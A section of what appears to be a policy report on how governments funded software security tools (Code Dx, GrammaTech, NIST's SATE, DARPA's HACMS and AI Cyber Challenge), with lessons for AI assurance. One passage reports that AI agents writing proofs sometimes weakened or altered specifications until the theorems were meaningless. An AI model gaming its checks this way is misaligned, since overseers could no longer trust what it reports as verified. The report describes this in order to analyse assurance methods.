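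The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the development of Code Dx with SBIR awards. The first was $99,000, according to Newsday. Inknowvation, which tracks SBIR awards, lists $1,036,995 in Phase II awards from 2010 to 2014. Secure Decisions (2012) released the first version for evaluation at a DHS meeting on software assurance in June 2012. DHS then featured Code Dx on its website for software developers, and NIST listed it on a site about testing tools. This publicity cost the government almost nothing, and a small firm with no marketing staff would have struggled to get it elsewhere.

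By version 1.1 the developers thought that Code Dx was ready to sell, but they had nobody to sell it. They told DHS that commercial success would also take a plan, staff for marketing, sales and support, and the money to pay them. They asked a DHS pilot programme to help with some of this work, including signing up customers who would vouch for the product, contacting security trainers and writing plug-ins for code editors. The firm would fund the rest itself, possibly with help from venture investors. The pilot was an attempt to spend public money on the kind of commercial work that Cigital's grants had not covered and that Fortify had done instead.

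Code Dx became a separate company in 2015. Two years later it had nine employees and customers including NASA, Honeywell and Raytheon. In June 2021 Synopsys (2021) announced that it had bought the company, whose product could by then combine results from more than 75 outside tools. Synopsys, a large supplier of chip-design software that also sold security testing tools, was already a Code Dx partner. It did not disclose the price and described the terms as not material to its finances.

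Synopsys sold its software testing business in September 2024 for up to $2.1 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Synopsys Completes Sale of Software Integrity Business* (2024). That business included many larger products, so the price is little guide to the value of Code Dx. According to the public record, a little over $1.1 million in awards helped to produce a tool that large organisations bought, but there isn't enough information to judge whether the awards were a good investment.

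### GrammaTech

GrammaTech is the clearest example of a testing company that relied on research contracts. Researchers from Cornell University founded it in 1988, and it developed the static analysis tool CodeSonar. DARPA's *Injecting Vulnerabilities for Configurable Cyber-defense* (2020) reports that the firm had won 80 SBIR and 45 STTR awards, about four a year since its founding, and had 107 employees. HigherGov, a commercial index of federal spending, puts GrammaTech's federal contracts and subcontracts at about $199 million. That total is approximate and includes a lot of research unrelated to CodeSonar.

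Around its twenty-fifth anniversary, GrammaTech announced that agencies had chosen six of the eight proposals it had submitted in the previous four months, worth more than $8.25 million, and had not yet decided on the other two. That success rate is far above the usual one for SBIR applications.

Steady contracts let the company work on problems that take a long time. One was analyzing compiled programs whose source code is missing, which matters to a military that runs a lot of old software. GrammaTech spent eight years on this with researchers at the University of Wisconsin, with funding from the Army, Navy, Air Force, DARPA and DHS. Private investors would probably not have waited that long for a first prototype. One ATP winner told its funders that venture capitalists wanted a return within 18 to 24 months. Kleiner Perkins waited much longer for a return on Fortify, but Fortify started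 with technology that already worked.

Some of the research reached users only on a small scale. GrammaTech used DARPA SBIR money to build Bug-Injector, which inserts known flaws into an existing program so that developers can check whether their security tools find them. Each flaw comes with proof that an attacker could exploit it. NIST and the NSA used Bug-Injector, and DARPA published the project as a success story. DARPA reports $239,394 in Phase III money for it, which came through a subcontract on an NSA project.

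CodeSonar found commercial customers, but GrammaTech, which built it, eventually sold it. In September 2023, GrammaTech announced that the investment firm Battery Ventures had bought its products division, which became a new company called CodeSecure. GrammaTech kept the government research. CodeSecure has since merged with AdaCore, which makes tools for safety-critical software, according to Verifysoft's *AdaCore and CodeSecure have merged* (2026). Engineers can still buy CodeSonar 38 years after GrammaTech's founding, so the outcome was not a failure. But contract research and product sales require different skills, and GrammaTech's owners evidently decided that the two businesses were worth more apart.

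### How often does this work?

These three histories cannot show how often such projects succeed. People write about companies like Fortify because they succeeded, DARPA chooses which projects to publish as success stories, and organizations rarely announce that they have abandoned a prototype. Estimating the success rate would require a list of projects drawn up before the results were known.

There are two such lists for ATP. White and Gallaher, whom NIST paid, examined all 24 projects that ATP chose between 1994 and 1997 for its programme on reusable software components. Two were Cigital's. By December 2000, 16 had reached commercialisation, although some of the products had no revenue yet. Two had met their technical goals without producing a product, four had failed to finish, and two were still running.

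Few of the failures had much to do with science. Two groups of companies failed to set up their planned joint ventures. One firm couldn't hire the experts it had promised, and another changed its priorities after a merger. Where the technology worked, one company had misjudged demand, and another dropped its new technology after buying a firm that already sold something similar. In a partly successful project, the intended customers liked the prototype but wouldn't risk changing how they made their own software.

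White and Gallaher estimated that the programme would return $10.50 to society for every dollar that ATP and the companies spent. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because they counted the costs of all 24 projects but the benefits of only eight, chosen because they looked likely to do well. But it is generous in others, because the benefits include forecasts of future sales and rely on the companies' own estimates of what customers would pay, and the study had no comparison group to show what the companies would have done without ATP.

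The returns were also very uneven. Three of the 24 projects each produced enough to cover the cost of the entire programme. A funder that picked four of the 24 at random would have had a 56% chance of missing all three. A small programme for AI assurance tools could therefore easily look like a failure, even if its method of choosing projects was sound.

In *Taking a Step Back*, Ruegg rated the first 50 completed ATP projects, from all fields of technology, and put 16% in the top category. That 16% may be a better guide to the chance of a clear success than the two-thirds of software projects that reached commercialisation, because some of those products hardly sold.

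Both numbers depend on when the evaluators assessed the projects. According to Shipp, Chang and Wisniewski, ATP rated projects using short case studies made two to three years after funding ended. Cigital's security project was due to end in January 2001, so on that schedule a rating would have come in 2003 or early 2004. At that point, Cigital had been unable to sell its prototype scanner and had just licensed it to a four-person start-up. ATP ended before the sale to HP. The White House budget office had been working with Congress to end the programme, and recorded that work as completed after the president signed the America COMPETES Act in August 2007.

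### Testing the testing tools

Buyers of static analysis tools, like buyers of AI assurance now, couldn't easily tell a good tool from a bad one. NIST addressed this through its Software Assurance Metrics and Tool Evaluation (SAMATE) project, which develops ways to measure how well such tools work. In 2008 SAMATE held its first Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE). NIST researchers gave toolmakers a set of programs, the toolmakers ran their own tools on them and sent back the warnings, and the researchers checked some of the warnings. Everyone then met to discuss the results.

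Eight tools took part in the first round (Route Fifty, *NIST test puts software analysis tools through their paces*, 2009). Okun, Gaucher and Black (2009) hoped that the exercise would support research, encourage toolmakers to improve their products and speed up adoption. Christey, who had judged warnings for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, wrote in *The Static Analysis Market and You* (2008) that the human analysis was "neither reliable nor repeatable". He saw the first round as a way to learn how to evaluate tools.

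One difficulty is that nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can say what share of them a tool has found. For the sixth round, which Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) ran from 2018 to 2023, NIST added flaws of its own to real software. In one test the researchers inserted 75 bugs by hand into Wireshark, a program of about two million lines that inspects network traffic. Loembe, in *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, describes three measures that this made possible:

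- Recall is the share of the bugs that a tool finds. A tool that found 30 of the 75 would have a recall of 40%.
- Discrimination is the share of those detected bugs for which the tool stops warning once the bug has gone. A tool that flags the repaired code as well has probably just flagged something that looks suspicious.
- Overlap is the number of tools that find the same bug, which indicates how much a buyer would gain from a second tool.

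GrammaTech's SBIR award led to only a small sale, but it also helped improve the material available for testing everyone's tools. One of the company's researchers presented Bug-Injector at the round's 2019 workshop, just before a NIST researcher spoke about bug injection in SATE, according to NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI Workshop* (2019). Phase III totals leave out this benefit.

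SATE never ranked tools for buyers. In *SATE VI Background*, Okun (2019) advised against using NIST's analysis to rate or choose tools, because in practice users write their own rules and suppress false positives, and NIST had not considered factors such as the user interface. He encouraged people to use the test programs and the method instead. A large bank's engineers could do that, but a small buyer probably couldn't.

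The lack of a ranking may have helped persuade toolmakers to take part, since they did not risk losing publicly. *SATE VI Workshop* (2019), written by the developers of the analysis tool Frama-C, describes the exercise as valuable because it gives toolmakers visibility and users feedback. All the toolmakers at the workshop already supported SARIF, a common format for warnings, or planned to. A common format makes it easier to combine the results of several tools, the problem Code Dx had set out to solve.

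NIST's method could carry over to AI. Researchers could train a model with a known defect, give it to the makers of several evaluation tools and see which tools find the defect. The tests would have to be more frequent, though. Okun and colleagues planned SATE as an annual event, but NIST held six rounds in 15 years, and Delaitre (2023) announced the report on the sixth almost four years after its workshop. That round used a version of Wireshark from 2009, which matters little for a tool that looks for buffer overflows, because programmers still make the same mistakes. But a buyer could learn very little about the models on sale from an AI evaluation tool that had been shown to work only on a four-year-old model.

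## What did DARPA's formal methods programmes achieve?

Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of some kinds, whereas static analysis tools can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical description of what the program must do, and then prove that the code always meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, but for decades hardly anyone used them on real products. Donaldson (2026) recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a fellow PhD student told him "nobody is ever going to use this stuff".

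DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from about 2012 to 2017, aimed to produce vehicle software that remote attackers could not take over.

### How DARPA ran the programme

Unlike an SBIR award, a DARPA programme has a manager who sets one goal for all the teams. Managers serve limited terms and have a lot of freedom to choose teams and change direction. Kathleen Fisher started HACMS, and John Launchbury and Raymond Richards also managed it. Their retrospective, *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), is the fullest account of how it worked, though they are describing their own programme.

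Some teams worked on ground vehicles and others on aircraft. The aircraft teams included Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian research centre NICTA, later called Data61. They used a small open-source quadcopter that everyone on the programme could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. Only researchers with ties to Boeing had access to the helicopter. The researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter, and people who knew the helicopter then applied it there. As a result, university groups that would normally have stopped at a published paper had engineers waiting to use their software.

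DARPA split the work into three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, the developers had to hand over working vehicles to a separate "Red Team" of professional attackers. Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, led this team with the security-testing company AIS and Oxford University, under a contract that lasted for the whole programme. The attackers had six weeks to attack each vehicle, with access to all the source code and design documents. They could not touch the vehicle, because DARPA was interested in remote attacks, which one person could launch against many vehicles at once.

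The Red Team also attacked the original vehicles to give the programme a baseline, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The attackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, order it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

The HACMS developers did not choose their testers, and the testers did not depend on them for access or payment. Most buyers of AI assurance have no such arrangement. DARPA did, however, pay both sides and decide which attacks counted. Early on, it ruled many aspects of communications security out of the programme's scope.

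### What the teams proved

In the first phase, the teams replaced most of the quadcopter's software. Galois designed Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows, and rewrote the flight control and radio code in it. The new quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code.

The researchers proved that the quadcopter as a whole was free of memory errors, would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually pass any valid message it received to the motor controller. These properties don't guarantee that the quadcopter flies well, and the first version could do only about 80% of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints.

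The second phase added the programme's most thoroughly verified component, a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the hardware. It keeps other programs apart and decides which of them can communicate. NICTA had proved that every behaviour of seL4's C code matches its specification. NICTA had also proved that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without permission and, if engineers configure the system suitably, can't read it either.

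*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how Boeing's engineers used seL4 to protect the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The engineers first moved the existing software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. Next they split the software across several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally they rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software in its own virtual machine. The programme called this a "seismic retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes.

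The evidence behind each part of the finished mission computer varied a lot:

| Part of the mission computer | Evidence that it was safe |
|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | Proofs that the code matches its specification and keeps programs apart |
| Code that connects the components and starts the system | Proofs for one type of connection, and for a model of the start-up program but not for its code |
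| Communications, cryptography and mission management | Written in Ivory, so free of memory errors, but without a proof that they do the right thing |
| Network software | Ordinary C code, carefully written |
| Camera and Wi-Fi software | None, since it ran on standard Linux and the engineers expected it to have flaws |

The argument that these parts together made the aircraft secure was informal. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and they did not cover timing channels, which leak one program's secrets to another through how long operations take. In the third phase, the researchers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and proved that its code met its specification.

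The main achievement was protecting large, mostly unverified software systems with a small amount of verified code. In one system, about 10,000 lines of verified code isolated a full copy of Linux from the flight controls.

### What the Red Team found

At the end of the first phase, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the new quadcopter by radio and failed. A DARPA testing expert called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

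In the second, harder test, DARPA gave the attackers full administrator control of the Linux section, as if they had already broken into the camera software. They destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not get out of the section or affect the flying. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

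Draper's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

Some of these weaknesses came from poor specifications. The testers got an aircraft to violate its geofence, and they made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Code can match its specification exactly and the vehicle can still do something its designers never wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications, which the testers expected because DARPA had put much of that subject out of scope. The testers also found that non-experts could misuse the verification tools and overestimate the guarantees they had. That matters because Boeing's own engineers, not verification researchers,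 did most of the work on the helicopter.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so any competent redesign would have helped, and HACMS had no comparison vehicle secured by conventional methods. The best evidence that the proofs helped is the test in which attackers started inside the Linux section, because only seL4 and its configuration separated them from the rest of the computer.

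Evidence from outside the programme supports this. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his group had found 325 bugs in C compilers, which translate C code into processor instructions, by feeding them random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which the French researcher Xavier Leroy had verified. Its bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the group had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

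DARPA (2025) now advertises tools that can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all military systems. Draper's findings do not support such a broad claim. The proofs rule out specific kinds of flaw in specific pieces of code, and only if the specification is right and its assumptions hold.

### Who kept using the tools

DARPA did not pay for the original seL4 proof, and CompCert also existed before HACMS. Fisher and colleagues say the two projects were crucial to the decision to fund HACMS, because they suggested it might work. HACMS paid to extend seL4 and put it into vehicles.

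CompCert and seL4 both have users outside DARPA. CompCert is a commercial product, and companies use seL4, which is free, in aerospace and internet-connected devices. Oxford, which was on the test team, used some of its HACMS money to rewrite FDR, a tool from the 1990s that checks whether a model of a system obeys its specification, and made it at least ten times faster.

The programme also attracted some military interest. According to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*, DARPA hired the company to apply the HACMS techniques to US Navy programmes. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, says the programme led to a clause in a defence authorisation act that told the Pentagon to study such methods. But telling the Pentagon to study a method creates much less demand than requiring suppliers to use it. Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military contracts would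 require proofs, and that companies would then reuse their new skills in civilian products such as insulin pumps.

DARPA has continued to fund much of the work. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* traces one line of projects from HACMS through the CASE programme to PROVERS, which DARPA (2023) announced as a way to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads one PROVERS team, whose members include four American and Australian universities and the companies DornerWorks and Proofcraft (Hardin, 2025). The team has an open drone platform and a restricted Collins one, the same pairing that HACMS used.

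By 2025, the team had run Collins's existing drone software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Running the software in a virtual machine is the first step of the retrofit that Boeing had finished eight years earlier. Klein and colleagues describe this step as groundwork, because putting a whole system into one virtual machine adds no security until engineers start to split it up. Collins had to begin again because its product was different, which suggests that each new system still takes a lot of work.

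Darren Cofer, who leads the Collins research, told a workshop in July 2026 that big technology companies use formal methods at scale but that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers, according to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026). According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the agency is funding the transfer of its tools to the military services and plans an "accelerator" that would support 18-month projects between toolmakers and defence contractors. DARPA is trying to move its tools from research into use with more push funding, whereas Fortify relied on venture capital and commercial customers.

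### Why verification stayed a niche

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and by 2017 its proofs ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. That is about two hours of expert work per line for the proof alone, and the team spent nine more person-years on its tools and methods. The ratio varies widely between projects. CompCert needed a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler, while RockSalt, a checker for web browsers, needed about 100.

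*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post by one of seL4's developers, puts the kernel's cost at less than $400 per line, excluding the tools, which comes to at most about $3.5 million. A similar kernel without proofs cost a half to a third as much. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification to a high security standard, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. Both comparisons come from people who want verification to succeed, but they are plausible together. Proof therefore looks cheap only to companies that have to buy expensive certification anyway.

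Few people could do the work. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Maintenance was also a problem, because changing the code can break the proof. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Few companies that release new versions every month could accept that much effort.

Somebody also has to write the specification. This is fairly easy for a compiler, since the translated program should do the same thing as the original. An operating system kernel has no such short specification, and Fisher and colleagues think this is one reason the seL4 kernel took so much more effort than the CompCert compiler.

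Demand was also weak, because software companies have rarely had to pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products. Cheaper methods with weaker guarantees spread much further than full proofs. Facebook's Infer, for example, checks each change to the company's code in under ten minutes, but only for a few types of error. An Amazon engineer who wanted colleagues to try a formal method avoided the term "formal" and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

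### What changed when AI started writing proofs

AI systems are well suited to this work because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A proof checker will reject any wrong proof that a language model suggests. Donaldson dates the big improvement to the models of late 2025. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that an AI system could prove seL4 theorems that account for 36% of the proof lines in its test. When the researchers gave it the opening part of each human proof, it saved 71% of the human effort on average.

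A much larger result followed within months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating system kernel that universities use for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, about two-thirds as many as seL4. The work took the two MIT researchers 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting some computers. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is under 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for the seL4 proof.

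The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and includes a detailed model of the hardware, both of which the original seL4 proof left out. Unlike the seL4 proofs, it doesn't show that a program's secrets are safe from other programs. It also doesn't show that the system will always keep making progress. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

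This work makes two old obstacles, maintaining proofs and verifying existing software, look much smaller. The researchers changed the xv6 code 26 times during the project, and the agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying code that was not designed for verification, but xv6 was such a program, and the researchers changed very little in it apart from fixing bugs.

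Writing the specification is still hard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of instructions, and the agents made no progress for days when the researchers had not fully understood a problem. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it was meaningless. Near the end, the researchers learned that a crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but nobody had read that part.

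A proof checker doesn't catch such mistakes, because the theorem is true but isn't the one people wanted. People still need to read the statement of the theorem and everything it depends on. For xv6's main theorem, that means about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a standard model of the processor about 21,000 lines long. This is much less than 1.27 million lines, but reading it still takes an expert. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of how one person and a group of AI agents took a proved chip design to manufacture in a few weeks, similarly argues that AI has cut the cost of producing proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

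Even so, the change could matter a lot for small companies. The AI subscriptions for xv6 cost about 2% of an average $150,000 defence Phase I award, so the main expense would be a few months of skilled people's time. Verifying a small, critical component used to need years of institutional funding, but may now fit within a single SBIR project. One public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026), cited HACMS in a call for teams to build verified security software with AI.

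### Why a neural network is harder to verify

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less when the thing to verify is a neural network, because there is usually no specification to prove it against. People train a network when they can't write down the rule they want it to follow. A specification for a program that recognises pedestrians would have to define, for every possible combination of pixels, whether the image shows a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, so developers supply labelled examples, which give the right answer only for the images they include. Chatbots are even harder to specify, since "give helpful answers and don't assist criminals" is far from a mathematical statement.

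Researchers can specify narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to an image won't change the network's answer. But a network with that property could still mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post.

The ordinary software around a network is a better target for formal verification. Donaldson and his collaborators are verifying the software that runs language models, with ARIA funding. That software has a clear specification, because the next word is a fixed mathematical function of the previous words and the model's weights (its internal numbers). A proof that the software meets this specification could assure evaluators that a fast commercial version computes the same thing as the model they tested. The proof would hold whether the model's answers were good or bad.

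The other option is to assume that the network will fail and isolate it, as HACMS did with the camera software. A verified monitor could stop an AI agent from opening certain files or spending more than a set amount, without anyone needing to understand why the agent tried. This works for harms that a simple boundary can prevent. Klein and colleagues point out that even an isolated camera can send false data through the channel it is allowed to use, and a chatbot's bad advice reaches its user in the same way. Boundaries also need correct specifications. The Red Team got an aircraft past a geofence, and a geofence is far easier to specify than good advice.

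## What can a challenge prize do that a grant cannot?

DARPA chose the HACMS teams before they had built anything, much as other agencies choose SBIR winners from proposals. With a challenge prize, anyone who meets the entry conditions can try the task, and the funder pays after seeing the results. DARPA has run two such contests for software that finds and fixes security flaws.

### The case for paying for results

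Grant reviewers have to judge a team mostly by its plans and record, and the people who write the best proposals may not build the best tools. After paying the grant, the funder can't easily tell how hard the team is working on the problem. A prize reduces both problems because teams that expect to lose tend to stay away and teams that do little work don't win.

Prizes also attract people the funder would not have picked. SBIR awards go only to small companies that are mostly American-owned, so a university or a large foreign firm can't win one. Other entrants have no record in the field, so their grant applications would look weak.

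A contest also shows how well each tool works compared with the others, because every entrant does the same task under the same conditions. NIST never ranked the static analysis tools it examined, but prize money gives toolmakers a reason to accept a public ranking, even though they might lose.

The main drawback is that entrants pay for their own work. Suppose ten teams each spend $150,000 to compete for $2 million. Entering is profitable on average, since a one-in-ten chance of $2 million is worth $200,000, but nine teams lose everything they spent. A large company can absorb that loss, but a start-up with $200,000 in the bank might not survive it. The teams also duplicate much of each other's work.

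The funder must also be able to score the task. Before anyone starts, it must define success precisely enough to settle disputes when millions of dollars are at stake. Entrants will do whatever earns points, whether or not it is what the funder wanted.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem

From 2014 to 2016, DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which entrants built systems that had to attack and defend software with no human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the next contest by some of its competitors and organisers, describes the setting as artificial. The systems worked on compiled programs that DARPA had customised and that ran on a special operating system. Each system tried to break its opponents' programs while repairing its own.

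An artificial setting makes scoring easier, but the organisers still needed rules for cases such as ties. According to DARPA's *CGC FAQ*, if several systems tie, the organisers drop those systems' points from the last round and, if they are still tied, from the round before.

Mayhem won the final in 2016, but the prize did not create its maker, ForAllSecure. The company had come out of Carnegie Mellon University in 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Bugcrowd brings Mayhem AI to bear on ethical hacking community*.

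ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a product that looks for bugs in customers' software. The Stack's *Bugcrowd swoops on fuzzing firm Mayhem Security* reports that the company had a $45 million contract with the Defense Department and claimed in 2020 to be protecting some of the department's most critical systems. The company raised $36 million from investors, including $21 million in 2022, and named Cloudflare and Deloitte as customers. It later renamed itself Mayhem Security.

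In November 2025, Bugcrowd (2025), which organises freelance hackers to test companies' software, announced that it had bought Mayhem Security for an undisclosed price. Mayhem had 11 employees, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. Bugcrowd told a reporter that the purchase had nearly doubled its own valuation, according to SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*. Bugcrowd's last reported valuation was more than $1 billion, so this would make an 11-person firm worth something like a billion dollars, which is hard to believe without more evidence.

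Mayhem was sold nine years after it won the prize, and Fortify about seven years after it was founded. Both needed venture capital. Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, also had a large military contract, which probably did more than the prize to keep it in business. The prize may have helped ForAllSecure win that contract, since few start-ups can show a buyer that their product beat its rivals in public. But the company might have found customers anyway, and there is no equally good company that narrowly lost the contest to compare it with.

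### How DARPA set up the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. Entrants had to build systems that use large language models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. ARPA-H, the US agency for high-risk health research, joined in March 2024 because hospitals depend on such software. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and DARPA announced the winners of the final in August 2025.

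DARPA originally planned to combine grants with a prize in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). It intended to pay up to seven small businesses through an SBIR call, while everyone else competed without funding. On 13 December 2023, DARPA cancelled the call and replaced it with a prize competition for small businesses. The seven companies that won $1 million each in advance therefore received no SBIR money, as DARPA confirms. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) cite the America COMPETES Act's section on prize competitions as the legal basis for the whole contest.

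The change made the process quicker. Companies had until 15 January 2024 to submit a concept paper, and DARPA scheduled payment for 18 March, nine weeks later, compared with up to 180 days for most SBIR awards. In other ways the small business prizes resembled grants, because DARPA chose the winners from their concept papers, before they had shown that anything worked. According to DARPA (2024), a panel of government experts scored each paper on the feasibility of the idea, the soundness of the technical approach, the plan for releasing the code and the overall quality.

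To collect the $2 million semifinal prize and go on to the final, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had to agree to release their systems as open-source software afterwards, according to DARPA (2024). ForAllSecure, by contrast, sold a patented product after its win. The open-source condition gave the public the tools, but the teams gave up some of the advantage that a company usually needs to attract investors.

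### The scoring rule

In the final, DARPA's computers sent each team's system a series of tasks. The system had 12 hours for each task that covered a whole program and six hours for each that covered a proposed change to one. Each task came with one or more test harnesses, which feed data into the program.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the following points:

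| Submission | Points before deductions |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program crash, showing that a flaw is real | 2 |
| A patch that fixes a flaw and leaves the program working | 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether a warning report is genuine | 1 |
| A bundle that links an input, a patch or a warning report for the same flaw | Up to 7 if right, down to −7 if wrong |

The value of the first three fell as time passed:

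time multiplier = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

The points for an answer fell steadily from full value at the start to half at the deadline. Suppose a system worked on a whole program and submitted a crashing input and a good patch after three hours, with nine hours left. The multiplier would be 0.5 + 9/24, or 0.875, so the input would earn 1.75 points and the patch 5.25, for a total of 7. If the system also linked the two correctly in a bundle, it would earn half as much again, bringing the total to 10.5. If it linked the patch to the wrong input, it would lose 3.5 points, leaving 3.5.

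DARPA also multiplied each task's total by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were right:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The fourth power means the rule barely penalises occasional mistakes. A system that was right 90% of the time lost about 0.01% of its points, compared with 6% for one that was right 50% of the time and 13% at 40%. Without the penalty, a system could have submitted hundreds of guesses and scored points for any that were right.

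The scoring weights reflect what would help the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. A crash report gives them more work, while a good patch saves them some, so DARPA gave patches three times as many points. It deducted points for a wrong bundle because a volunteer would have to investigate a connection that doesn't exist.

Organisers can automate most of this scoring, because a program either crashes or it doesn't. Patches are harder to score, because a patch can stop one crashing input without fixing the flaw, or remove the flaw by removing a feature people need. To earn points, a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, and the patched program had to pass its functional tests. DARPA also threatened to disqualify teams for unrealistic patches that hid a problem, or for exploiting loopholes in the scoring.

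### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, by contrast, a flaw was worth the same however long a system took to find it, and speed mattered only as the final tiebreaker, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). Each further discovery added less to a system's score, but every patch kept its full value. A diversity multiplier could as much as double the score of a system that handled many types of flaw. DARPA dropped the multiplier for the final, where the variety of tasks rewarded breadth instead.

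In the semifinal, a system could patch only flaws it had found itself, which Zhang and colleagues say was unfair to systems that were good at repairs but poor at discovery. For the final, DARPA accepted patches from systems that had not found a crashing input, and started testing patches against inputs from all the teams. *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, the security company that finished second, explains that these tests pushed teams to repair the underlying cause of a flaw, since a patch that merely blocked one known input would probably fail on another team's.

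DARPA also changed the accuracy penalty for the final. In the semifinal, the penalty depended on the number of wrong submissions across the whole contest, which was harsh on systems that attempted a lot, and it counted finding the same flaw twice as a mistake. In the final, it depended on the share of wrong submissions within each task and ignored duplicate crashing inputs, which are useful for testing patches.

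The working conditions also became more realistic. In the semifinal, systems ran in a sealed environment with no internet access, and teams could not use language models they had trained themselves. In the final, teams ran their own systems on Microsoft's cloud and could use custom models if they made them public.

DARPA took a long time to get the test right. It asked for public comment on the first draft of the semifinal rules in December 2023. The organisers ran private trials from January to March 2025, then held three unscored rounds with the teams. Zhang and colleagues say these rounds exposed problems on both sides that would have caused failures in the final. A funder that wants to run a prize quickly may have to skip this work and risk scores that mean little.

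### What the systems found and fixed

The scored round of the final ran for 142.7 hours, almost six days, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The 48 scored tasks used 24 real open-source projects, ranging from a library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network tool with 4.9 million. NIST had also used Wireshark to test static analysis tools.

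The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration, so that the language models could not recall the answers from their training data. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the semifinal.

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for these results. Carney counted 70 planted flaws in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager's slides for the award ceremony, so the systems had found 77% of the flaws (54) and fixed 61% (43). The contest's administrator later decided that there had been only 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68% for the same 54 and 43 flaws, with a note explaining the correction.

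The corrected announcement also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems had identified. It is a share of all 63 flaws, and the systems fixed 80% of those they found. Of the 59 flaws planted for the semifinal, systems found 37% and fixed 25%. The improvement is large, but the two rounds used different projects and rules, so it is only a rough measure of progress.

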